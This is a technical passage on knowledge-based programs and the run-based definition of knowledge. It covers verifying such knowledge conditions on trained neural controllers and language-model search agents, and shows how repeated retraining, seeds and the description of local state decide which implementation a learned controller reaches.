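For some tasks, the required knowledge is enough to justify acting. An agent that knows the largest number can safely print it. But the clerk may know that the machine knows about the funds before the machine has paid, and in that case the clerk should not post the receipt yet. Anyone who turns a necessary condition into an instruction, as in the programs for consensus, must show separately that acting on the condition is safe.

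The principle also does not show that an agent uses what it knows. Suppose the cash machine stands in a lobby whose door opens only for customers with funds, and it pays anyone who presses a button. It obeys the bank's rule, so it knows at each payout that the account has funds, although it has no connection to the bank. A second machine might display the customer's balance but pay regardless of the amount. A third might check the balance and pay only if there is enough money. As long as the door works, all three make the same payouts and know at each one that the account has funds. If the door starts letting everyone in, only the third machine still obeys the rule.

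Finally, the principle applies only if p holds at every payout in every run that can occur. A million correct payouts do not establish this, because in some untested run the machine may be in the same local state while the account is empty.

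## Checking a knowledge condition on a trained controller

To find out what a trained controller knows, we need the set of runs that can occur. Once we have described the controller's setting, we can work out that set as we would for a hand-written protocol.

### From a trained policy to a set of runs

Once training has ended and the parameters are frozen, a neural network is a fixed function from inputs to outputs. With a rule for turning the outputs into an action, it is a protocol. Many controllers also have a recurrent memory, a list of numbers that the network updates at every step and receives back as an input at the next. Hosseini, Lomuscio and Paoletti (2025), in *LTL Verification of Memoryful Neural Agents*, describe such a controller by a function r:

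**r(observation, memory) = (action, new memory)**

After the action, the environment moves to one of the states its transition relation allows, and the new state determines the next observation. This relation combines the environment's protocol with the transition function τ. G₀ consists of the possible starting values of the environment and the memory, and Ψ contains all runs.

The table applies the same mapping to a language model that searches the web.

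| Part of the framework | Recurrent network that steers a robot | Language model that searches the web |
|---|---|---|
| Protocol | frozen parameters and the rule for choosing an action | the same |
| Local state | current observation and recurrent memory | text in the context window |
| Context | the simulator, or the place where the robot will work | the search engine and the pages it may return |
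| Run | one episode | one search, from question to answer |

For a fixed protocol and context, a controller with observation o and memory h knows p if p is true in every environment state that can occur with o and h.

The analyst still has to define the local state and the context correctly. If the controller keeps learning while in use, its parameters belong to the local state because they change from step to step. Text that has dropped out of the context window is no longer part of the local state. A simulator and a real building are different contexts, so a robot with the same parameters, observation and memory in both may know where it is in the simulator but not in the building, for example because its wheels sometimes slip on the real floor.

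### Two requirements in one instruction

A controller that implements the program "if K(p), act" must act if and only if it knows p.

We can check the first requirement without evaluating knowledge. If the local state determines the action, a controller that acts only when p is true also knows p whenever it acts, by the knowledge of preconditions principle. Conversely, whatever it knows is true. The first requirement is therefore equivalent to a property of single runs:

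**At every point where the controller acts, p is true.**

The second requirement compares different runs. When the controller does not act, it must not know p, so the system must contain a counterexample:

**For every point where the controller does not act, there is a point with the same local state where p is false.**

A controller that meets both requirements is a de facto implementation of the program.

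Suppose we train a network to halt the robot at position 2, 3 or 4 using only the current sensor reading. If the network learns to halt at readings of 3 and 4 but not 5, the robot can drive past position 4 and halt at position 5. One such run is enough to show that the network violates the first requirement.

A network that learns never to halt violates only the second requirement. We can't detect this fault from a single run, because we have to show that some reading, such as 3, never occurs outside the goal in any run.

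### Exact checks of small networks

Exact methods work on the closed loop, in which the controller and the environment repeatedly act on each other. Most of them assume that the network consists of ReLU neurons, which output their input if it is positive and 0 otherwise. If we know which neurons have a positive input, the network reduces to linear equations. A checker therefore uses a yes-or-no variable for each neuron at each step to represent whether its input is positive. It gives the resulting constraints to a solver for mixed-integer linear programs, which are linear constraints over real and integer variables. The solver searches for a starting state and a series of environment moves that violate the property after t steps. If there are none, the property holds at step t in every run.

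The difficulty grows quickly with the number of time steps. Two layers of 32 neurons over ten steps need 640 yes-or-no variables. Hosseini and colleagues reduce this number by first calculating a range for each neuron's input. A neuron whose range is entirely positive or entirely negative needs no variable. The ranges alone sometimes prove the property, but they cannot prove that a violation occurs, because they include values the inputs never take.

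They compared their method with two earlier ones on a network of this size that lands a simulated spacecraft in wind. A 2019 method by Akintunde and others copies the network once per step, producing one very large network without memory. The method in *Bounded and Unbounded Verification of RNN-Based Agents in Non-deterministic Environments* (Hosseini and Lomuscio, 2023) encodes the recurrent network directly. The table shows how long each method took to check that the spacecraft's tilt is less than π/30, or 6 degrees, after a given number of steps.

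| Steps | Copied network | Direct encoding | Direct encoding with ranges |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 23 s | 6 s | under 0.1 s |
| 3 | 414 s | 26 s | 0.2 s |
| 5 | 8,649 s | 78 s | 50 s |
| 10 | stopped at 10,000 s | 1,392 s | 396 s |

Checking a controller for a fixed number of steps does not show what it does afterwards. To prove that a property always holds, Hosseini and colleagues look for an inductive invariant, a set of states that contains all the starting states and that the system can never leave. If the property holds in every state in this set, it always holds. They tried this on networks that balance a pole on a moving cart. They proved within 12 seconds that a network with two layers of 16 neurons keeps the pole balanced indefinitely, and showed within 3 seconds that a network with a single layer of 16 neurons does not meet the same limits. For a single layer of 32 neurons, the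 time ranged from 41 seconds to more than 10,000, depending on the permitted angle.

These results apply to a piecewise-linear approximation of the cart and pole, because the real equations of motion contain trigonometric functions. If the approximation leaves out a run that can occur, the proof does not cover that run.

No algorithm can decide every question about a recurrent controller's behaviour over unlimited time, since recurrent networks can simulate any computer. In *Formal verification of neural agents in non-deterministic environments*, Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues claim the same for ReLU networks without memory. Hosseini and colleagues reject the proof because it builds a discontinuous function from finitely many ReLU neurons, which can produce only continuous functions. Lomuscio is an author of both papers. For a limited number of steps the problem is decidable, but it is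 PSPACE-hard for the properties that Akintunde and colleagues consider.

Akintunde, Botoeva and colleagues, in *Verifying Strategic Abilities of Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems*, study agents that are only partly learned. A neural network interprets what the agent perceives, and ordinary code chooses the action. *Formal Verification of Parameterised Neural-symbolic Multi-agent Systems* (2024) extends the approach to any number of identical agents by reducing the problem to systems with a bounded number. Its experiments use a social dilemma game about guarding.

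### Which of these properties concern knowledge

None of these properties contains a knowledge operator. Hosseini and colleagues use linear temporal logic, which has operators for "always", "eventually" and "until". The work on networks without memory uses a logic that can also distinguish what happens on all future paths from what happens on some. The properties in the paper on strategic abilities describe what agents can bring about by choosing suitable actions. The 2024 paper calls its models "neural interpreted systems", but the formulas it checks are also temporal.

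A temporal checker is enough for the first requirement. We can add a variable to the environment that records whether the controller has just acted and whether p was true when it did, then check that the controller never acts when p is false. If the network is deterministic, this also proves that the controller knows p whenever it acts, although neither the formula nor the checker uses a knowledge operator.

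The second requirement does concern knowledge. Alpturer and colleagues tested a requirement of this kind when they checked whether consensus protocols decide as early as possible, but they did so only on small, hand-written protocols with finitely many states.

Local propositions, the kind of condition that Baukus and van der Meyden tested in place of knowledge, help with part of the problem. Lomuscio and Penczek (2007), in *Logic Column 19*, mention early work that used them to translate questions about knowledge into ordinary temporal logic. For a trained controller, we could choose such a condition v on the local state and have a temporal checker prove that p is true whenever v is. If we then find a run in which v is true and the controller does not act, we have proved that it violates the second requirement. For the robot that never halts, v could be "the reading is 3".

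This check can expose a fault but cannot rule one out, because the controller may also know p in local states where v is false. To prove that the controller meets the second requirement, we need a counterexample to p for every local state in which it does not act. When observations and memories are real numbers, there may be infinitely many such states, so we cannot list the counterexamples one by one.

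### What a sample of runs can show

For larger networks, the usual approach is to run the controller many times and look for violations. If it acts even once when p is false, it did not know p in that local state, so the first requirement fails even if that state never occurs again.

If no violation occurs, we can only draw a conclusion about probability. Suppose that a run contains a violation with probability q. The probability of seeing no violation in 3,000 independent runs is then:

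**(1 − q)³⁰⁰⁰**

If each run independently has probability q of a violation, the probability of seeing none in 3,000 runs is (1 − q)^3000, which equals 0.05 when q is 0.000998. After 3,000 runs without a violation, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%, which could still mean almost 1,000 violations in a million runs. Reducing the bound to one in a million would take about 3 million runs without a violation, and no finite number of runs would establish knowledge.

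The bound does support a claim about degrees of belief. Suppose that the controller is deterministic and acts exactly once in every run. By the theorem of Zamir and Moses, if p is true in at least 99.9% of its acts, its average belief in p when it acts is at least 0.999. Its belief is therefore at least 0.99 in at least 90% of its acts. This assumes that the test runs come from the same distribution as the deployment runs. The assumption fails if an opponent searches for the controller's weak points.

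For the second requirement, sampling works the other way round. Suppose the controller does nothing in some local state. If we later find the same local state with p false, the controller did not know p there and was right not to act. If we never find such a case, either the controller knows p and should have acted, or our sample has missed the counterexample. A network with a detailed memory may never be in exactly the same local state twice, and then we would learn very little from sampling.

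Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, tackle the related problem of finding out which memories a network can have in a given situation. They fix a state of the world, such as a robot's place in a grid with obstacles, and ask what share of the possible memories would make the network choose a bad action there. They prove that calculating this share exactly is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting all the solutions of a satisfiability problem, so they estimate it instead:

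1. During training, record which memories occur in which states of the world.
2. Use these records to train a classifier that predicts whether a given memory can occur in a given state.
3. Draw memories at random and keep only those that the classifier accepts for the chosen state.
4. Give each of these to the network, together with the observation, and count the bad actions.

A standard inequality gives the number of samples needed. In the worked example, the classifier is 99% accurate. Estimating the true share to within 5 percentage points with 99.9% confidence takes about 10,400 accepted memories, plus another 10,400 or so examples to measure the classifier's accuracy.

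The next table compares three ways of estimating the share of memories that lead to a collision. The exhaustive method uses the same classifier but covers the memories systematically. Unfiltered sampling does not use the classifier.

| Grid | Numbers in the memory | Exhaustive method | Filtered sampling | Unfiltered sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 | 4 | 1.43% in 216 s | 1.42% in 0.03 s | 23.87% |
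| 8 × 8 | 8 | 13.01% in 1,051 s | 13.37% in 0.02 s | 21.24% |
| 16 × 16 | 12 | stopped at 45 minutes | 0.79% in 0.02 s | 4.94% |

Unfiltered sampling greatly overstates the danger because most of the random memories can never occur. The filtered estimates agree closely with the exhaustive ones wherever both are available. But on the largest grid the margin of error is 2.61 percentage points, so the estimate of 0.79% is compatible with no violations. The percentages also weight all possible memories equally, whereas in deployment some occur far more often than others.

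A knowledge check would have to fix the observation and memory and vary the state of the world, whereas Marzari and Marchesini do the reverse. Both checks depend on which memories can occur with which states, so in principle we could use their classifier in the other direction, by fixing a memory, listing the states the classifier accepts for it, and checking whether p is true in all of them. But even a classifier with high average accuracy might wrongly reject the only state where p is false, and the controller would then appear to know p when it does not.

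### Letting a language model judge what an agent knows

We cannot even write down the context properly for a language model that searches the web. Suppose its task requires the fact that Chinese laborers helped to build the Canadian Pacific Railway. The past does not depend on what the agent searches for, so this fact is true in every run, and by definition the agent knows it before its first search. To avoid this result, we would have to include runs in which history went differently and say what the web would contain in each, but nobody has a list of such runs.

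*KnowGPO* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a method for training search agents, replaces the definition of knowledge with a language model's judgment. For each training question, one language model breaks the question down into the simple facts an agent needs to derive the answer, with placeholders for unknown names. It then fills in the names using the correct answer and one successful search. After each step of a search, another language model reads what the agent has done and found so far and judges which of the facts this material establishes. The established facts form the agent's "knowledge state", and a fact stays in that state once it has been added.

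The training method uses these states to decide which searches were useful. Ordinary outcome-based training gives every step in an attempt the same credit, based on whether the final answer was right. KnowGPO also rewards a step for each new fact it establishes, and compares that step only with others that began from the same knowledge state, possibly in other attempts at the same question. The final answer has a weight of 0.7 and this comparison a weight of 0.3.

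Steps can be compared this way only if different attempts reach the same state. In a test with 55,571 steps, 97.8% shared their knowledge state with at least one other step. When Chen and colleagues instead grouped steps by the similarity of the retrieved text, only 51.8% matched another step. Steps with similar text can also differ in what the agent knows. In one pair with almost identical search results, one agent had established none of the 12 facts it needed and the other had established 8.

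Chen and colleagues trained the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B with KnowGPO and three other methods. GRPO rewards only the final answer. GiGPO also compares steps with similar search results, and IGPO rewards steps that raise the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. The table shows the percentage of questions each version answered correctly on four sets of search tasks.

| Training | Xbench-2505 | Xbench-2510 | BrowseComp-ZH | GAIA |
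|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 39.0 | 29.0 | 30.1 | 31.1 |
| GRPO | 46.0 | 34.0 | 32.9 | 35.0 |
| GiGPO | 44.0 | 35.0 | 37.3 | 35.0 |
| IGPO | 46.0 | 34.0 | 32.2 | 37.9 |
| KnowGPO | 48.0 | 36.0 | 38.8 | 40.2 |
| KnowGPO with a weight of 0 for steps | 45.0 | 28.0 | 34.0 | 34.0 |

KnowGPO has the best result in every column, but some of its leads may be due to chance. In the last row, the weight for steps is 0, so the formula rewards only the final answer, as GRPO does. This version should therefore perform like GRPO, yet the two differ by 6 points on Xbench-2510 and by about 1 point elsewhere. If these gaps reflect chance differences between training runs, KnowGPO's 2-point lead over GRPO on each Xbench set is weak evidence of an improvement. Its leads of more than 5 points on the other two sets are better evidence.

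The accuracy of the knowledge states depends on the accuracy of the judge. Chen and colleagues compared five language models with human annotators on 200 searches and chose DeepSeek-v3.2, which agreed with the annotators on 94.7% of individual facts. The weakest candidate, GPT-4o-mini, agreed on 61.4%. Even with DeepSeek-v3.2, all 12 facts in a knowledge state would be right only about 52% of the time if its errors were independent.

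An example from Chen and colleagues shows how a judge can go wrong. The fact in question was that the Canadian Chinese community had helped build the railway, but the pages mentioned only Chinese laborers. The judge's instructions give this exact substitution as an example of a mismatch to reject. DeepSeek-v3.2 accepted it on the grounds that the laborers were part of the community. Chen and colleagues present this as good judgment because the model combined evidence from several steps.

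A judged knowledge state also differs from knowledge in the interpreted-systems sense. The judge checks whether the text supports a fact, not whether the agent could have found the same text if the fact were false. A page that is right by accident therefore counts as much as a reliable one. Established facts also stay in the set, which amounts to assuming that the agent has perfect recall, even if the relevant page is no longer in its context window.

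KnowGPO imposes neither requirement of a knowledge-based program. An agent that guesses the right answer after establishing only a few facts still receives the full reward for its answer. Chen and colleagues report that the trained agent adapts the length of its search, but the GRPO agent shows a similar pattern. On questions that both agents solved, the KnowGPO agent averaged 6.3 searches and the GRPO agent 7.0. On questions that neither solved, the averages were 10.9 and 11.4.

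A designer could use the judge to test whether an agent answers only after establishing every fact it needs. The test would require questions with known answers, because the list of facts depends on the answer. A deployed agent therefore could not use it to check whether it knows enough to answer a new question.

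## Which implementation repeated training reaches

Checks on a trained controller take its parameters as fixed. During training the parameters change, and so do the runs that can occur and what the controller knows in each local state. For a network meant to follow the robot's program, "if K(the position is 2, 3 or 4), halt", the right action at a reading of 4 depends on what the network does at a reading of 5. The program has two implementations, and only one always stops the robot in the goal.

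### Relabel and retrain

The following thought experiment is a derivation from the definitions, not a published result. A trainer has a simulator that shows facts hidden from the controller, such as the robot's true position. The trainer wants a controller for "if K(p), act" and repeats four steps:

1. Run the current controller and record every run that can occur.
2. For each local state in these runs, check whether p is true every time the state occurs. If so, label the state "act". Otherwise label it "do nothing".
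3. Train the next controller to follow the labels.
4. Return to step 1 with the new controller.

Assume that the trainer really does see every possible run and that the network reproduces the labels exactly.

Suppose that at some stage the new controller does the same as the old one in every local state that occurs. The labels came from the old controller's own runs, so the old controller already acts exactly where it knows p, which makes it a de facto implementation of the program. Conversely, if the current controller is an implementation, the labels match what it already does, and training leaves its behavior unchanged. Training can therefore settle only on an implementation, and it never settles if there is none. If there are several, training could end at any of them with zero error, so the error does not help the trainer choose between them.

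De Haan and colleagues use a similar cycle to define the meaning of programs, but they always start from a system in which everything can happen, whereas a trainer starts from whatever controller is available.

### Readings that never occur

The labels cover only local states that occur in the current controller's runs. The next controller may produce other runs, so the trainer also needs a rule for unseen states. By definition, any knowledge test Kp passes in a state that never occurs. Fagin and colleagues point out that in such a state the agent "knows" even a statement that is always false. A trainer who takes this definition literally will label every unseen state "act", while a more cautious trainer defaults to "do nothing".

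The table shows the result of one cycle of training for several versions of the robot. The robot can move past a position only if some reading there does not make it halt. For example, a robot that halts on readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5 never gets past position 3, where the reading must be 2, 3 or 4.

| Controller halts at | Positions it can reach | Seen readings that pass | Unseen readings | Next controller, unseen means "act" | Next controller, unseen means "do nothing" |
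|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| no reading | all | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 3 | all | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |
| 3, 4, 5 | 0 to 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 and above | 3 and above | 3, 4, 5 |
| 3 and above | 0 to 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 6 and above | 3 and above | 3, 4, 5 |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 0 to 3 | 3, 4 | 5 and above | 3 and above | 3, 4 |
| 3, 4 | all | 3 | none | 3 | 3 |

A network that initially never halts adopts the narrow protocol after one cycle and keeps it. This protocol is safe but can miss the goal. A network that starts with the wide protocol, halting at 3, 4 and 5, keeps its behavior under either rule.

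If the first network halts at readings of 2, 3, 4 and 5, the result depends on the rule for unseen readings. This network can wrongly halt at position 1 with a reading of 2. The labels correct that mistake under both rules, but the robot never reaches position 4, so the trainer has no data for a reading of 5. If the rule is to act on unseen readings, the next network halts at 3 and above, which always stops the robot in the goal. If the rule is to do nothing, the next network halts only at 3 and 4. The robot can then get past position 4, so training reaches the narrow protocol one cycle later.

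The cautious default gives the worse result here, but the literal rule can prevent training from settling at all. Suppose the first network halts at readings of 4, 5 and 6, which is a little too late. The robot can reach position 5 but not 6, so readings of 7 and above never occur. Of the readings that do occur, only 3 passes the test, so under the literal rule the next network halts at 3 and at everything from 7 up. The robot can then reach position 8, so the next network halts at 3 and at everything from 10 up, the one after that at 3 and at everything from 13 up, and the series never ends. Every network in it sometimes halts outside the goal. An implementation is safe because it acts only on knowledge, but these networks are not implementations, so they lack that guarantee. With the cautious default, the same start leads to the narrow protocol in one cycle.

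A real network follows neither rule exactly, because it extrapolates from the labels it has. If it has learned to halt at 3 and 4 but not at 2 or below, the simplest rule that fits is a threshold between 2 and 3. A network that learns this threshold also halts at 5, so it reaches the implementation that always stops in the goal. A network with a separate setting for each reading would leave its setting for 5 unchanged.

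Too little data can have a similar effect. Suppose the robot follows the narrow protocol and moves forward in every round, with the three possible readings equally likely at each position. It misses the goal with probability (2/3)³, or about 30%. If the trainer records only ten runs, there is a 3% chance that the robot stops in the goal in all of them. The data then contain no counterexample for readings of 4 and above, and under the literal rule the next network halts at all those readings. More data will not reverse the change, because the label for a reading of 4, though wrong for the narrow protocol, is right for the new network.

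### When training alternates forever

The "never" program for setting a bit has no implementation, so repeated training cannot settle on a controller. If a controller does nothing, its runs produce the label "set the bit", so the next controller sets the bit immediately. The runs of that controller produce the label "do nothing", so training returns to the first controller and alternates between the two forever.

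A controller that chooses between the two controllers at random is not an implementation. The test also fails in a system that contains both kinds of run, so the program requires the agent to do nothing, but the random controller sometimes sets the bit. Training on its labels produces the controller that does nothing.

The closest studied parallel is performative prediction, in which a deployed model changes the data it will later be trained on. For example, a bank's credit model affects what applicants report about themselves. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces gives the same model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) states conditions under which repeated retraining converges to a unique stable model. The loss function must be smooth and strongly convex, meaning that it curves upward by at least a fixed amount everywhere, and a small change in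 the model must cause only a small change in the data. Convergence is not guaranteed if any of these conditions fails.

Knowledge tests do not satisfy the last condition. One more run in which the robot reaches position 5 can change the label for a reading of 4, however rare that run is.

Farina and Perdomo (2026), in *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, recall an example without a stable model. A model predicts a number between 0 and 1, and the outcome is 0 if the prediction is above 1/2 and 1 otherwise. Retraining on the latest outcome makes the predictions alternate between 0 and 1 forever, as in the bit program. Even when stable models exist, they can be hard to find. Farina and Perdomo cite a proof that finding one is PPAD-hard when a model affects its data strongly enough, and no efficient algorithm is known for PPAD-hard problems. *On the Computational Complexity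 of Performative Prediction* (2026) notes that the failure of retraining does not by itself prove that stable models are hard to find.

Randomizing does help in this setting, however. Farina and Perdomo prove that a random mixture of models can be stable no matter how the data depend on the model. They use a learning algorithm whose average loss approaches that of the best fixed model in hindsight, and choose at random among the models it has produced. In the example, one such algorithm trains each model on all outcomes so far. Starting from 0, its predictions are 1, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2, 3/5 and so on, which approach 1/2. About half the outcomes are 0 and half 1, and no single prediction would have had a noticeably lower average squared error.

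A mixture of models only has to do well on average, whereas a knowledge test depends on every run. If we replace knowledge with a degree of belief, a random controller can satisfy a version of the "never" program. Suppose the agent has only one chance to set the bit. The agent must set the bit if it assigns probability above 1/2 to the bit never being 1, must not set it if the probability is below 1/2, and may do either at exactly 1/2. An agent that sets the bit with probability 1/2 obeys this program.

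### Rewarding the robot for halting

A designer who wants the robot to halt can add this requirement to the program and reject the narrow protocol, but the trainer still has to find the wide one. An obvious method is to give the network a reward of 1 for halting in the goal, a penalty of c for halting outside it, and 0 for never halting. The table gives the results for four controllers, again assuming that the robot moves in every round and that the three readings are equally likely.

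| Controller halts at | Halts in the goal | Halts outside the goal | Never halts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 70.4% | 0% | 29.6% |
| 3, 4 | 92.6% | 2.5% | 4.9% |
| 3, 5 | 85.2% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| 3, 4, 5 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

The wide protocol is best for any penalty c. But suppose training starts from the narrow protocol and changes the action at one reading at a time, keeping only changes that raise the average reward. Adding 4 raises the chance of halting in the goal by 6/27 and the chance of halting outside it by 2/81, so it raises the reward only if c is below 9. Adding 5 first raises the reward only if c is below 1.8, and no other single change raises it at all. With a penalty above 9, training stays at the narrow protocol because it can reach the wide one only through a controller that sometimes halts outside the goal. A designer who sets a high penalty for safety may therefore get a robot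 that often fails to halt, although a perfectly safe controller that always halts exists.

### Adding a clock or memory

If the robot has a clock, the wide implementation is the only implementation of its program. Repeated relabeling and retraining then reaches it from any starting point, because each cycle settles the labels for one more time step, as each stage does in the proof of the uniqueness theorem. Every state that occurs at the settled times is in the data, so the rule for unseen states makes no difference. A task that lasts T rounds needs at most T cycles.

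If the robot has a clock and starts with the narrow protocol, it learns in the first cycle to halt at readings of 4 and 5 at time 4, when it cannot yet be past position 4. It then cannot be at position 5 at time 5, so in the second cycle it learns to halt at the same readings at time 5 as well. Each later cycle adds one more time step.

*Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026) reports a similar effect of adding information to the local state. Agents were trained on a simulated genetic therapy task that requires a sequence of gene modifications, with 50 runs per method, each using a different random seed. Without an added component called the cause state, ordinary Q-learning produced a dense group of low scores and a wide range of higher ones. Sixteen of the 50 agents completed the sequence at most 15% of the time. With the cause state, all the scores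 were close together at the top. The experiment did not involve knowledge tests, and the extra information may simply have made the task easier to learn.

### What seeds and starting models decide

If neither the specification nor the local state determines the outcome, it depends on details of training that the designer may not have chosen deliberately. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2022) described a related problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. They call a training procedure underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training domain. These models can still behave differently once deployed.

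Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, found such differences between controllers that behaved identically in the training environment. They trained 100 networks with different seeds to imitate an optimal controller for a simulated taxi, which has to complete five jobs without running out of fuel. Using a model checker, they proved that 82 of the networks took the same actions in every situation they could reach and always completed the five jobs. They then gave five of these networks longer tasks. The table shows the probability that each completed all its jobs.

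| Network | 5 jobs | 6 jobs | 7 jobs | 8 jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 23% |
| 3 | 100% | 50% | 0% | 0% |
| 4 | 100% | 87.5% | 17.6% | 0% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 94% | 0% |

An optimal controller completes even ten jobs with certainty. The five networks are like protocols that differ only in local states that never occur in the five-job environment, so no test there could have distinguished them by their actions. A longer task makes some of those states occur. Relabeling and retraining can have the same effect, since the next controller's runs may reach states that the previous one never visited.

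In the thought experiment, the starting controller often decides the outcome. *Pretraining Representation Lottery Determines Fine-tuning Generalization* (Yang and Park, 2026) measured how much a starting model can matter. Yang and Park pretrained 278 small language models on statements about the relative positions of cities, changing only the seed. The models' final losses were within 5% of each other. They then trained each model to compute angles between lines joining cities. In each training example, the cities were either all in the Americas or all elsewhere. On questions that mixed the two groups, peak accuracy ranged from 7% to 50%, and only 15 models reached 30%. On new questions of the trained kind, median accuracy was 89%, and models that failed on mixed questions did as well as those that succeeded.

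They also tried to improve weak models by training them to imitate a strong one. Copying the strong model's predictions on the pretraining text did not help with mixed questions later, but copying its internal representation of the cities raised accuracy to 27% or 28%. A model's behavior on familiar inputs was therefore a poor guide to how it would turn out after further training.

Repeating the second stage of training with 14 different seeds changed little for most of the models that Yang and Park tested. But models with the same starting parameters can also diverge. In *Fairness Beyond a Single Run* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy trained a speech recognition model six times from identical parameters. The seed could affect only the order of the data and which parts of the network were randomly disabled during training. On held-out recordings from the training source,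 the six error rates differed by no more than 0.04 percentage points. On recordings from another collection, they differed by up to 8.57 points, and the version with the lowest error rate on the first set had the highest on the second.

Training for three passes over the data instead of one did not reduce the differences in how well the versions served different groups of speakers. Increasing the data from 460 to 960 hours and adding more varied recordings reduced most of these differences. Ginjala and colleagues could not separate the effect of the added variety from that of the added quantity.

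More varied data would make the robot's training predictable too, but it would favor the wrong implementation. Suppose the trainer sometimes overrides the halt command so that the robot visits the whole track. Readings of 4 and 5 then also occur at position 5 in every cycle, so the test passes only at a reading of 3. Training reaches the narrow protocol in one cycle from any starting network, but the robot loses the knowledge it would have gained by reliably halting.

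## Where knowledge defined by runs differs from what a learned system can use

The robot needs only a threshold on its sensor to use what it knows at a reading of 3, 4 or 5. Other controllers may know facts that no practical computation could extract from their local states, so a designer who specifies "if K(p), act" may be describing a behavior that training cannot produce. An analyst using the definition by runs can also attribute too much or too little knowledge to a controller, depending on how they describe its states and surroundings.

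### Knowledge that takes too long to compute

Suppose a controller receives a 600-digit number, the product of two large primes, and must open a valve if the smaller prime ends in 3. The number has the same factors in every run, so the controller knows them as soon as it has the number. The program "if K(the smaller prime ends in 3), open the valve" has an implementation, because any function from local states to actions counts as a protocol. But nobody knows how to factor such numbers on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time, so there is little hope of training a network to do it. In the same sense, anyone who intercepts a message encrypted with a public key knows what it says, because only one message could have produced the encrypted text.

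This problem, known as logical omniscience, does not make all knowledge hard to use. When the thermometer reads 3, we only have to check three temperatures. Checking takes more work when many points share a local state, as with the robot with ten hidden switches, or when the fact is hard to evaluate even at a single point, as with the factors.

Halpern, Moses and Vardi responded with a second notion, algorithmic knowledge, which counts only what the agent's own procedure computes. They split the local state into an algorithm A and data ℓ. Given a fact p and the data, A always finishes and returns "yes", "no" or "?". Write Xᵢp for "agent i algorithmically knows p". Then:

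**Xᵢp is true at a point if and only if A(p, ℓ) = "yes", where A and ℓ are agent i's algorithm and data at that point.**

The answer "no" means that the agent does not know p, and "?" means that algorithm A cannot determine whether the agent knows p. The algorithm must be part of the local state, because otherwise the condition would be too easy to meet. At any point, either "always answer yes" or "always answer no" gives the right answer about the valve, but the controller cannot determine which one to run.

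An algorithm is sound if it answers "yes" only when Kp is true and "no" only when Kp is false. It is complete if it never answers "?". If the algorithm is sound, Xp implies Kp, and if it is also complete, Xp and Kp are equivalent. An algorithm that tries every divisor up to a million, and answers "?" if it finds none, is sound. It finds the factors of 15 but not those of the 600-digit number, so the agent no longer knows every consequence of its information.

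If a program tests X instead of K, we can evaluate each test from the local state alone, so the program determines its protocol directly. The circularity returns when we check soundness, because soundness depends on which runs occur. For the robot, a rule that answers "yes" at a reading of 3 is sound in the system it generates. So is a rule that answers "yes" at 3, 4 and 5, but a rule that answers "yes" at only 3 and 4 is not.

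In a trained network, the obvious candidate for A is the frozen parameters, with the input and memory as the data. But A takes a fact as input, and most controllers cannot be asked about a fact. If we train a deterministic controller for the single program "if K(p), act", we can count acting as "yes" and not acting as "?". Its algorithm is then sound exactly if it never acts when p is false. A language model can be asked about a fact, and its limited computation per word acts as a resource bound, but its answer may change with the wording of the question.

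We can also look for the answer in the network's activations, the numbers it computes internally, by training a small classifier called a probe. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, measured how much this adds to what a model's outputs reveal. They asked three language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters about 1,700 questions on subjects such as authors and spouses, and sampled 1,000 answers to each question. They defined knowledge, relative to a scoring method, as the share of correct-incorrect answer pairs in which the correct answer scores higher. A linear probe did better than every score based on the models' output probabilities, by 40% on average, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts.

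The model lacks this knowledge in the algorithmic sense because the probe is not part of its local state. A system that contains both the model and the probe can use the knowledge to some extent. Gekhman and colleagues trained the probe on about 2,000 other questions with known answers. When the probe chose among the model's sampled answers, accuracy was 12% higher, in relative terms, than with the model's usual answer. The probe cannot help if none of the sampled answers is correct.

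### How finely to describe the local state

Fagin and colleagues pointed out in 1986 that the analyst chooses how much detail to include in such an analysis. A machine that looks deterministic may be nondeterministic at the level of electrons, and a system of deterministic parts can be nondeterministic if the analyst leaves out a message buffer. The choice also affects knowledge, because adding detail to a local state can only remove points from a cell.

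Suppose we train a robot in 10,000 simulated rooms, each with its own wallpaper and a key behind one of two doors. If the robot's local state is the complete camera image, the wallpaper identifies the room. In the system of these rooms, the robot therefore knows where the key is, even if it has never entered that room. To follow the program "if K(the key is behind the left door), open it", the robot's network must then memorize 10,000 wallpapers, which will not help it in a new room.

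For standard language models, using the activations instead of the text in the context window does not give a coarser description, because different prompts almost surely produce different activations. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025) show this in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*. For any two different prompts, the distance between the model's states at the last token (the last word or part of a word) is a real-analytic function of the model's parameters, so it is zero either everywhere or only on a set of volume zero. They construct parameters for which it isn't zero, which rules out the first case. Random starting parameters avoid a set of volume zero with probability 1, and they prove that gradient descent does not move the parameters into it.

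In billions of comparisons on six models, no two prompts produced the same state. An algorithm can also reconstruct a prompt exactly from the activations at all its positions. Two prompts could share a state if the model rounds its numbers or uses non-smooth activation functions. Otherwise, different prompts produce different activations. A context of several thousand words may occur in only one run. Under the run-based definition, the model then knows everything that is true at that point, whether or not it can use it.

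A coarser description needs a justification, and one possible justification is that it ignores only differences that do not affect the controller's behavior. We can test this idea on the robot that never halts, which should violate the program "if K(the position is 2, 3 or 4), halt".

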